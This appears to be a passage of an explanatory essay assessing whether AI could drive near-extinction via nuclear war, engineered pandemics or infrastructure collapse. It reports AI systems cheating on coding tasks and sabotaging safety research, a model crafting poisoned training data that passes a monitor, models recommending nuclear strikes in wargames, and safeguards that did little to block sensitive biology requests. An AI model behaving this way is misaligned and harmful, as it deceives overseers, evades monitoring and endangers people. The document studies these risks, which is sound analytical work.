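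Researchers at OpenAI suggest that a model learns many personas from the text it is originally trained on, and that fine-tuning on bad data can strengthen an immoral one. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found some support for the idea that the tendency exists before fine-tuning. They used a model's internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning to partly predict which questions would draw misaligned answers afterwards.

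Later experiments have produced both stronger and less stable effects. A team at Imperial College London trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. These models gave malicious answers 40% of the time and were also more coherent. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports much lower rates of 1.75% to 5.25% after training on insecure code. A version of the data labelled "educational", in which the flawed code presumably had an innocent purpose, gave rates of 4.5% to 8%. The uncertainty is large, but if innocent purposes don't prevent the effect, malice in the training data can't be its only cause.

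*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) argues that the effect is much more brittle than earlier work implied, because it depended heavily on minor features of the data. Response length largely explained why a few good examples appeared to cure a misaligned model almost at once. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could misalign models, realign them and misalign them again.

Developers might produce such a model by accident, since the harmful data can look harmless. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) found that training a model to assert things it apparently "knew" were false could misalign it. Two automatic screens flagged at most 2.25% of the samples in any set of false statements, and they could not tell the sets that caused misalignment from those that didn't. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested whether such data could be made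 deliberately. They told a Claude model to write data that would misalign a small research model while passing a monitor like those Anthropic uses, and it succeeded after enough attempts. The team never deployed the resulting models, and Claude could practise against the monitor, which an outside attacker probably couldn't do. Screening is also only one of several defences.

### From hostile answers to mass killing

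Most of this evidence consists of models' answers to questions, which do reveal something about the models. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) compared 15 models and found that those that chose more harmful intentions also scored as more harmful, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would be a perfect match). But a model can give a harmful answer without being disposed to carry out a harmful plan.

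In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans describes a model that Anthropic trained in a setting where it learned to cheat on coding tasks. The model became misaligned more broadly, and when researchers had it help with safety research in a real codebase, it tried to sabotage the work. The harmful behavior had spread beyond the tasks on which it learned to cheat, though it was far less serious than killing people.

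To attempt mass killing, an AI would need a lasting aim. Betley's model was hostile only some of the time, and Evans describes such models as "not coherent". If a plan takes ten decisions and the model makes each one with hostile intent 20% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are hostile is one in 10 million. At the 40% rate from Imperial College, it is about one in 10,000. Real agents would probably be more consistent than this, because they read their own earlier work and may continue the same way, but a 20% rate of hostile answers is still very different from a 20% chance that a model would persist in trying to kill people.

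The model's hostility would also have to be of a kind that threatened human survival. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which introduces a standard test for the effect, warns that two models with the same overall rate of misalignment may be misaligned in entirely different ways. One might recommend scams while the other talked about exterminating people. Finally, the model would have to hide its aim. Betley's model rated its own alignment at 40 out of 100 and described its wishes when asked, so a developer who ran ordinary tests would have noticed. A model that was consistently murderous, competent and secretive would be far more dangerous, but none of these experiments produced one.

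### Is malice necessary?

Many writers on AI risk think malice is irrelevant to the danger. Sienicki and Sienicki call "Will AI hate humanity?" the wrong question, because a system can become dangerous by seeking resources or continued operation as a means to some other goal. The usual example is an AI given the job of making paperclips that uses up everything on Earth, including people, to make them. Nick Bostrom, quoted by Kallenborn and Ackerman, says such an AI might get rid of humans because they might threaten it and because their bodies are physical resources.

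Indifference works well as an explanation when the AI can do without people. In Critch and Tsimerman's unintentional scenario, people starve because machines no longer need farms or farmers. An immature AI that let people starve would lose the workers who kept its power stations running. In another of Critch and Tsimerman's stories, an AI realises that it could lose its electricity if humans died out. A weak AI that was merely indifferent to people, but could plan ahead, would have good reason to keep most of them alive.

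An AI without malice could still kill people by mistake. Torres imagines 500 people, each with a button that would destroy the world and a 1% chance per decade of pressing it accidentally. The chance that somebody presses a button within ten years is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%. But the example assumes that the weapon already exists and works at the press of a button, and building such a weapon is the hardest part.

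Without such a weapon, an accident has to get past many obstacles by luck. Suppose five safeguards stand between a fault and the deaths of billions, and each fails by chance one time in ten. All five would fail together once in 100,000 times. An attacker with the same one-in-ten chance on each try, but able to try each safeguard ten times, would have a 65% chance of getting past any given one and a 12% chance of getting past all five. Real defenders would react to the early attempts, so 12% is too high, but repeated attempts do seem to make success more likely. Kallenborn and Ackerman similarly conclude that a terrorist group might need only modest abilities to cause a global disaster unintentionally, but would also need highly unusual circumstances, whereas a deliberate attack depends more on ability and less on circumstances.

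Malicious intent matters more for a weak AI than for a strong one. A superintelligence might get past every safeguard while pursuing an unrelated goal, but a weaker system would have to search for gaps and keep trying after failures, which it is unlikely to do unless it, or the person using it, is trying to kill. The exception is a system connected to weapons that are ready to fire, which could cause a catastrophe without anyone intending it. Malice therefore makes less difference to the risk from nuclear arsenals than to the risk from engineered pandemics, where somebody would normally have to make the pathogen and spread it.

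## Nuclear war started or widened by AI

Nuclear arsenals are the main example of weapons kept ready to fire. A nuclear war could kill most of humanity, mainly through famine, but even the highest published estimates of the death toll are below 95% of the population.

### How AI could start a nuclear war

AI could raise the risk of nuclear war by operating inside nuclear command systems, operating around them or attacking them, according to a chapter on military AI by Maas, Matteucci and Cooke. The main routes differ in how much access the AI needs and which human mistake would let it succeed.

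One route to nuclear war is a false warning. In a close call in September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five missiles on their way from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false, partly because five missiles made little sense as a first strike, and did not report an attack. He was right, because the satellites had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as launches. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) presents Petrov as the sort of person people have in mind when they call for a "human in the loop".

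A war of this kind happens only if the warning system reports an attack that isn't happening, officers believe the report, and leaders launch before they learn the truth. The AI only has to be part of the warning system, and governments may well add it. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) says that existing systems already use semi-automated tools to detect and track possible launches, and that AI could improve how they process, verify and present the information.

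A more accurate system is not always safer, because people may trust it more. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system raises ten false alarms a decade and each has a 1% chance of leading to a launch, so the risk is about 10% per decade. If AI cut the false alarms to one a decade, but officers trusted the system so much that this one had a 20% chance of leading to a launch, the risk would double. This is why Petrov's distrust mattered as much as the quality of the satellites.

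A hostile AI, or a person using one, could instead deceive leaders with forged intelligence, fake intercepted orders or a fake video of a rival announcing an attack. Deception is the most plausible route for a weak AI in hiding, because it requires access only to channels that leaders rely on, not to nuclear systems. The leaders would have to believe the forgery, fail to check it against radar or by calling the other side, and be willing to strike first. Most forgeries would probably fail at one of these points, but checking is harder when a war has already started and communications are down. Keating describes a September 2026 CNN report about false intelligence from AI in the US military during the war with Iran, which shows that such information can enter a military's work in wartime even under human supervision.

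AI could also give bad advice. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that all the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Using a language model to summarise intelligence or draft options for a president would not break that promise. For its advice to cause harm, the model would need access to the planning staff, and the staff would have to pass on its recommendations without enough scrutiny. The model could do this without any hostile aim, by listing a nuclear threat among the reasonable options too often.

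Breaking into the command system requires the most access. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) describes three types of safeguard that nuclear states use. Cryptographic codes ensure that forces act only on genuine orders. Access limits on each part of the system prevent a single breach from releasing the whole arsenal. More than one party may also have to agree to commit the force. An intruder would have to defeat the codes or trick the people who hold them. The AI models that broke into companies in 2026 faced much weaker defences. Even a successful intruder might launch only a few missiles, but the other side could retaliate on a large scale. An intruder might also find it easier to corrupt the warning system than to send a launch order.

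AI could make war more likely even when it works well. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) considers AI that tracks an enemy's mobile missile launchers. A state that expects to lose its missiles in a surprise attack has a reason to fire them first, and it may act on that fear even if the tracking doesn't work.

All these routes become easier once a war has begun, because leaders then expect attacks and have less time to check. An AI might therefore be more likely to widen a war than to start one. RAND's *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* (2025) concludes that AI is unlikely to trigger a major war directly, because leaders tend to manage crises instead of escalating them, nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and human oversight and crisis-management mechanisms limit the risk. This is a good argument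 against a war caused by a single error, but a weaker one against an AI that deliberately attacks those mechanisms. It also assumes that human oversight keeps pace with the adoption of AI. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) warns that states are already integrating AI into nuclear systems without the safety and security frameworks needed to manage the consequences.

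### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested what advice language models might give by having them play national leaders. In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), five models played wargames among invented countries. All five escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

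*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) found far higher rates of nuclear use when GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of two nuclear powers. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose what they would actually do. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of games. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic strike, meaning an attack on the enemy's homeland.

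All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Models reached that level three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases came from a rule that simulated accidents by giving a nuclear move a 5–15% chance of escalating by one to three steps. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the rule turned both into all-out war. The accidental cases may be the more worrying finding for near-extinction, because they suggest that a model can cause an all-out nuclear war when it intends only a limited one.

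None of the models ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, and after a nuclear move the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain all of the increase.

The rules of the game also encouraged escalation. The side that chose the more extreme move gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two moves, and a large enough gain won the game, regardless of how many people were left alive. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn, so a model could win by destroying its opponent first. In a real war between two large nuclear powers, the survivors of the first strike would probably retaliate.

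League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, found much more restraint under different rules. Their AI players led two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute, set their own goals and described their moves freely. They avoided war, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. The players started using nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. This suggests that the objective can matter more than the model's disposition, but League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and do not know which difference from Payne's game explains the restraint.

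*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models as advisers to a country that could launch a nuclear strike on a defenceless rival and win at once, with no danger of retaliation. In English, GPT-5.2 recommended a launch every time, even when its side was already certain to win. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 90% of runs when its side would otherwise lose and never when it was level or ahead. Changing only the language a model reasoned in could alter its advice. In the scenario where its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 93% of runs when reasoning in English, but in 37% when instructed to reason in Japanese.

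By contrast, Jensen and colleagues found very little nuclear use when they asked eight models to choose among five responses to a crisis. Across 76 scenarios, each posed with different countries and wordings, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of answers. But a model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of prompts. For 24% of prompts, it mixed nuclear and non-nuclear answers, so a government that asked only once could get a nuclear recommendation by chance.

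Three of these studies tested GPT-5.2. It used nuclear weapons in 64% of Payne's games, in all of Touchent's English runs and in less than 2% of the answers it gave in Jensen and colleagues' study. The rate should be higher for games than for single answers because each game contains many decisions, but that can't explain Touchent's result, since that test also involved a single decision. The rate evidently depends heavily on the design of the test, so no single figure describes how willing a model is to use nuclear weapons.

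None of these rates estimates the risk of a real war, mainly because the experiments measure what a model recommends, while the danger depends on whether leaders would follow the recommendation. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. League and Dawson point out that wargames also push human players towards action, so a high rate may partly reflect the format. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with, and the models in the 2026 studies already have successors. Matlin (2026) argues in the position paper *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* that no wargame run with language models should inform policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case. The results still justify keeping such models away from nuclear planning, since their advice can change with the wording,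 the deadline or the language.

### How a nuclear war would kill

Blast, fire and radiation would kill people in and around the target cities within minutes to weeks. Fallout, radioactive dust that the wind carries from the explosions, would kill more people farther away. But most of the deaths would probably occur in places that no bomb had hit.

People would starve because of smoke from burning cities. The heat of the fires could lift soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would normally wash it out. There it could spread around the planet and block sunlight for years. Temperatures would drop, growing seasons would shorten and harvests would fail. In *Global food insecurity and famine*, Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022) simulated this sequence with models of the climate, crops and fisheries.

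Xia and colleagues estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. They found that even a little over 5 million tonnes of soot would cause mass food shortages in almost all countries, and that livestock and fish could not make up for the lost crops. In their scenario, a US–Russian war produces 150 million tonnes of soot and cuts world calorie production by 90% around four years later (Common Dreams, 2022).

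The calculation used the 2010 population, which Pearls and Irritations' *Ice age conditions after even “limited” nuclear war would starve billions* (2022) gives as 6.703 billion, so the shares below are based on that number rather than today's 8.2 billion. In the detailed results for the US–Russian war, about 5.34 billion people have no food by the end of the second year, and the attacks directly kill 360 million.

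| War and cause of death | Deaths | Share of 6.703 billion |
|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, famine | over 2 billion | over 30% |
| United States and Russia, famine | over 5 billion | over 75% |
| United States and Russia, famine and direct deaths | about 5.7 billion | about 85% |
| Needed for near-extinction | 6.37 billion | 95% |

Even the worst case, a nuclear war that killed 85% of today's population, would leave about 1.2 billion survivors, three times the maximum for near-extinction.

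The true number could be higher or lower. Xia and colleagues counted people without food at the end of the second year, but production would reach its lowest point later. A 90% fall in calories would still leave enough to feed about 10% of the population at the old rate, twice the 5% limit. However, the food might not be where the survivors were, and without fuel or government they might be unable to move it.

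However, the famine estimate assumes that international trade stops and that people adapt fairly little. Morgan Rivers and colleagues argued in 2024 that continued trade, rationing and a rapid switch to foods that need less sunlight could prevent much of the famine. No one knows whether countries that had just fought a nuclear war, or were starving, would keep trading. Later modelling has not made the estimated crop losses much smaller. In 2025, Yuning Shi and colleagues at Penn State estimated that the largest war they considered would cut maize production by about 80%.

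Researchers disagree most about how much soot would reach the stratosphere. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires from a war between India and Pakistan and found that little soot would rise that high, so the effect on the climate would be small. Robock and colleagues replied that the simulated area contained too little material to burn and did not represent a dense city. If Reisner's team is right and their result also holds for larger wars, famine would kill far fewer people and a nuclear war would fall far short of near-extinction. The figure of 5 billion deaths is best read as what could happen if cities burned intensely and the world food system broke down, not as the expected result of any nuclear war.

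### What a nuclear war would leave undone

In 2025, RAND researchers studied whether AI could cause human extinction. They concluded that it probably couldn't do so with nuclear weapons, even if it could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, gives the reasons in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). People are too numerous and too spread out for the explosions to hit everyone. Detonations over the areas with the most material to burn would still produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.

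These are good reasons to expect survivors, but they do not show that at least 5% of people would survive. Vermeer asked whether a war could kill everyone, so RAND's finding is compatible with near-extinction, such as a war that left only 100 million people alive. The reason to doubt near-extinction is the estimate by Xia and colleagues that 15% to 25% of humanity would be left even after a very bad war.

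Something else would have to kill most of those survivors. If the war left 25% of people alive, 80% of them would have to die to reach the threshold. If it left 15%, two-thirds would have to die. Sabotage of the remaining food supply could cause some of these deaths, and so could an epidemic among starving people with few working hospitals, particularly if an attacker had deliberately released a new pathogen.

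An immature AI would find it hard to add these things after the war, because the attacks could destroy its data centres and the power stations that supplied them. It would have to prepare the second blow in advance, unless the war itself caused it. A war started by a false alarm would involve no such preparation, so it could kill 95% of people only if the famine was worse than Xia and colleagues estimate, or if the collapse of food, power and medical care killed most of those who survived the famine.

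## Engineered pandemics made with AI help

Writers on AI risk name a pandemic more often than any other means of killing billions of people, mainly because a contagious disease spreads by itself. An attacker who uses nuclear weapons needs more warheads to kill more people, but each victim of a disease can infect others, so a higher death toll takes the attacker few extra resources. Starting from one person, 33 doublings would infect all 8.2 billion, though real epidemics slow down long before that as people become immune or avoid one another.

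Making a pathogen also takes far less industry than making a nuclear weapon, and no government has to be involved. An immature AI, or a person using one, might find this easier than getting into a nuclear command system. A pandemic would leave data centres and power stations standing but kill the people who run them, so it suits a human attacker, or an AI that misjudges whether it is ready to do without those people, better than a careful AI.

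### What the attack requires

A pandemic made with AI help could cause near-extinction only if six assumptions all hold.

| Assumption | Where it could fail |
|---|---|
| Somebody wants to kill most of humanity, or will risk doing so | Very few people do, even among violent groups |
| AI supplies the skill the attacker lacks | The model refuses, or gives bad advice that the attacker can't recognise as bad |
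| The attacker physically makes the pathogen | Experiments fail, suppliers refuse an order, or the police find the laboratory |
| The disease spreads widely before anyone detects it | Doctors notice it early, or it spreads poorly among real people |
| It kills nearly everyone it infects | It turns out milder than the attacker expected, or many people resist it |
| Vaccines, isolation and treatment all fail | Some countries close their borders in time, or enough people stay apart until a vaccine arrives |

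The last three assumptions are hard to satisfy together. A disease that killed almost everyone who caught it would frighten people into isolation much faster than Covid-19 did, so it would have to spread very widely before that reaction began. The attacker could not test this in advance. Some defences, such as masks and clean air, also work before anyone understands the pathogen, because they don't have to be redesigned for each new virus. RAND has studied how the United States could rely on physical protection in three catastrophic pandemic scenarios without an early vaccine.

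An AI acting alone would have a further problem with the third assumption, because it can't do physical work. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes early cases in which AI directs experiments and people carry them out, and suggests that laboratory work may later be automated. Until then, an AI would have to hire or deceive people who could do the work, and any of them might realise what they were making.

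### Written tests

Most of the research concerns the second assumption. Language models do very well on written biology tests. According to the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The UK AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that some models outperformed PhD-level biologists at troubleshooting.

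People with little biology training also do much better on such tests when they can use AI. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use several leading AI models with novices who had only the internet. Ten participants came from outside science and engineering, and 47 had a technical background. They worked on eight sets of problems, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets that had expert scores, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet.

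The models often scored higher on their own than the novices using them, so the novices' scores may understate what an AI could plan by itself. The models' safeguards did little to stop participants, 89.6% of whom reported little difficulty getting sensitive information.

None of these people had to make anything. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines how far such measurements fall short of estimating real-world risk, and the one large laboratory trial suggests the gap is considerable.

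### Success in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

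Four of the 77 AI users (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 others (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real difference. The results are compatible with anything from AI cutting a novice's chance of success by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

AI may have helped modestly. The AI group succeeded more often on four of the five tasks and on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the AI users became less confident that AI was useful, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

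Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that a lack of tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire through practice alone, only partly explained the novices' failures. They reviewed the transcripts and notebooks for one task, in which 60 AI users had got as far as requesting materials. The notebooks showed that 29 of them had tried an approach that could have worked, though the original analysis had counted 56 as having chosen correctly. Twelve succeeded, which is 41% of the 29, compared with 21% of the 56. So fewer of the failures can be put down to poor lab technique than it had seemed.

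The models in the trial often gave incorrect advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the most consequential mistakes, so repeating the trial with current models might well show a larger effect. But the 41% may be too optimistic, because the people who spotted the right approach may also have been better at laboratory work.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that an attacker's inexperience offers little protection because the simplest forms of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills. That is a good reason to worry about biological attacks in general, but it matters less for near-extinction, because no known epidemic has killed anything close to 95% of humanity. An attacker would probably have to create something new, which takes much rarer expertise.

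### Assessments by developers

Anthropic separates these two kinds of help in its safety assessments. A model meets the lower threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known types of weapon. It meets the higher one if it could replace the rare specialists needed to develop new types. Both thresholds concern catastrophic harm, which in one of Anthropic's exercises meant an event significantly worse than Covid-19, a level of harm still far short of near-extinction.

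Anthropic's *System card* (2025) reports that the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 could give serious help of the more basic kind, and that it released the model with stronger safeguards. As a precaution, Anthropic has also treated its more capable recent models as having reached the lower threshold, but it has not found that any has crossed the higher one.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported a trial in which biologists with PhDs but no weapons expertise wrote complete laboratory instructions for producing a known virus. Graders looked for 18 critical errors, any one of which would have guaranteed failure. The 12 people who used Claude Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average, significantly fewer than the six who had only the internet. The ten who used the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Mythos Preview working alone averaged 4.0 over five runs.

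None of the instructions would have worked, and even the best set contained two critical errors. The groups were small, so the comparisons are noisy. In an earlier trial, people using Opus 4.5, an even older model, made an average of only 5.6 errors, though they had an extra day. The near tie between the 12 biologists and the unaided AI may be the most relevant result for an AI with its own harmful aim, since it suggests that the AI would lose little by planning without a biologist.

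Anthropic also gave ten biologists up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe. The graders judged no plan to be both highly dependent on the model's help and likely to succeed. Specialists working with the model did better and could construct scenarios that they considered largely feasible. At present, AI seems to help experts more than novices.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, explains why the company placed the model below the higher threshold. The model had few new ideas, showed poor strategic judgment and often made mistakes that only an expert would catch. It also told users that practical obstacles would not be a problem, and stopped only when somebody challenged it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reported only modest differences from Mythos 5.1.

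The verdict was the same for Mythos 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from a research-planning exercise in which no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, although most participants believed they could not have finished in time without the model. Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict but complains that nobody outside the company can tell what score would have changed it, and doubts that this kind of test will catch the decisive improvement in advance. The complaint is fair, because a company is grading its own product, often with a small panel, against a standard that leaves much to judgment.

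Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, discusses five cases of worrying biological research that Anthropic found among Claude's users in 2026. The users were scientists, not novices, which suggests that the people best placed to misuse AI may already have a laboratory. The cases don't show how many would-be attackers there are, because research can be dangerous without anyone intending harm.

### How much experts think AI adds

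*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives a similar increase for lone attackers. If AI enables an extra 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make a dangerous pathogen, and helps them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.15% to 1.0% in its model. This adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the added probability gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Near-extinction would require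 more than 5,000 times as many.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, most of the superforecasters (people with an excellent record of prediction) and experts in biosecurity and virology slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 after seeing the results of the trial by Hong and colleagues. They also thought that if a future trial found a fivefold benefit from AI, the chance of such an outbreak would only double. This smaller increase makes sense if laboratory skill is just one of several obstacles.

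These forecasts support the claim that AI could make a deadly epidemic several times more likely. They don't give the chance of near-extinction, because none includes an estimate of what share of such epidemics would kill nearly everyone.

### From a terrible pandemic to 95% dead

The worst epidemics in history killed much smaller shares of humanity.

| Epidemic | Population | Share who died | Period |
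|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 | World | roughly 0.1% to 0.25% | a few years |
| Influenza of 1918 | World | up to 5.4% | about two years |
| Black Death | Europe | around half | about five years |
| Epidemics and conquest after 1492 | Indigenous peoples of the Americas | about 90% | about a century |

The figure for the Americas comes from Alexander Koch and colleagues, who estimated in 2019 that about 56 million people had died by 1600, roughly a tenth of humanity then. These deaths are the closest precedent for near-extinction on a continental scale. But several diseases arrived in successive waves among people with no vaccines and little or no immunity, and war, enslavement and hunger added to the deaths. Even so, the same death rate worldwide today would leave 820 million people alive, twice the maximum for near-extinction.

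A single disease would have to be extreme in two ways at once, because

share of people killed = share infected × share of the infected who die

For a disease alone to kill 95% of people, it must infect at least 95% of them and kill at least 95% of those infected. If 97% of people caught it, it would have to kill 98% of those infected. A disease that killed half of its victims would leave 4.1 billion people alive even if everyone caught it. Hunger and the breakdown of services could cause some of the remaining deaths, but after a pandemic that killed 80% of people, three-quarters of the survivors would still have to die.

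Isolation protects people only while it lasts. In 1918, American Samoa kept infected ships away and recorded no influenza deaths, while about a fifth of the population died in nearby Western Samoa. But when the disease reached the remote Alaskan village of Brevig Mission, it killed 72 of the 80 residents.

Isolated places could prevent extinction much more easily than near-extinction. A few thousand uninfected people on a remote island or in a purpose-built refuge would be enough for humanity to survive, but avoiding near-extinction would require more than 410 million survivors. Australia and New Zealand, which kept Covid-19 largely out for more than a year, have only about 33 million people between them. If nearly everyone who caught the disease died, large countries would have to keep it out too, or hundreds of millions of people would have to avoid infection in places where it was spreading.

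The RAND team that doubted nuclear war could kill everyone called pandemics a plausible extinction threat. In Scientific American, Vermeer calculates that a disease with a death rate of 99.99% would still leave more than 800,000 people alive, a near-extinction far beyond the 95% line. But the team judged that people could probably design pathogens that kill nearly everyone they infect, and that AI could help spread them quickly around the world. The main obstacle it found was that some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find another way to infect or kill them.

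This judgment is about what is possible, not how likely it is. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament considered biological risks less likely than either nuclear weapons or AI to cause a catastrophe or extinction. The two findings are compatible, since a pandemic could kill more people than a nuclear war and still be less likely to happen. The forecasts predate the AI models in the 2025 and 2026 trials.

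Vermeer lists four things an AI would need to wipe out humanity by any of the routes his team studied. It would have to aim to cause extinction, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating after society collapsed. He adds that none of the team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident.

Near-extinction requires less than extinction, because the attacker wouldn't need to aim for extinction or keep functioning after the disease had spread. It would still need a way to produce the pathogen and enough secrecy to release it. An immature AI can't run the world without people, so it would probably fail Vermeer's fourth condition. As its power supply and human helpers disappeared, it would lose the means to hunt for communities that had isolated themselves.

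## Failure of power, food and transport systems, and attacks by machines

An AI without weapons could still kill people by disabling the systems that supply their food, water and power. If those systems failed worldwide for more than a year, billions could starve. Near-extinction would take more than that, because people can grow a lot of food without industry, and hundreds of millions already live without electricity. Killing nearly everyone with drones or robots would require far more machines than any country can build today.

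### From computer failure to famine

Computers control power grids, pipelines, railways and ports, so a widespread computer failure could black out a whole country. Without electricity, pumps stop, so taps run dry, sewage backs up, and filling stations can't get fuel out of their tanks. Trucks then stop delivering food, and hospitals run out of fuel for their generators. Factories also stop making fertilizer, which reduces the next harvest.

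Each failure makes the others harder to repair. Power stations need fuel, fuel deliveries need trucks and working phones, and repair crews need all of these. *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain* (Blouin, Herwix and colleagues, 2024) presents a model that links the grid, fuel, the internet, transport and the workforce, and tests it against Venezuela's 2019 blackouts.

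A smaller version of this chain occurred in southern China in 2008, when an ice storm caused widespread power failures. According to *Review on modeling the societal impact of infrastructure disruptions due to disasters* (2024), the failures disrupted water supplies, railways and medical care. Food ran short and prices rose in 11 provinces.

How quickly people starve depends on what is in storage. A large city has little food of its own and needs constant deliveries. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the world has four to seven months of food in reserve and enough diesel for about a year of farm work. Fertilizer would run short much sooner, since the yearly surplus is only about a tenth of what farmers use.

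### Crop losses without industry

Moersdorf and several co-authors work with the research group ALLFED, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters. They fitted a statistical model to the yields of four crops that provide 57% of the calories people eat. The model relates yields to climate, soil, irrigation, machinery, pesticides and nitrogen. They used it to predict yields if the whole world lost electricity.

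In the first year, farmers still have fuel for their machines but have lost their electric irrigation pumps and about 90% of their fertilizer and pesticides. From the second year, they have no fuel, factory-made fertilizer or pesticides, and they plough with cattle.

| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield once stocks run out |
|---|---|---|
| Corn | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
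| Wheat | 37% | 48% |

The losses are greatest where farming is most industrial. Parts of Central Europe could lose up to 75% of their yield, while Africa would lose about 26% on average. Moersdorf and colleagues think the real losses would probably be larger than their model predicts, partly because they had no data on seeds. Most corn, for example, grows from hybrid seed that farmers buy from large companies, which might no longer be able to supply it. An earlier estimate, based on a return to pre-industrial yields, was a 60% loss.

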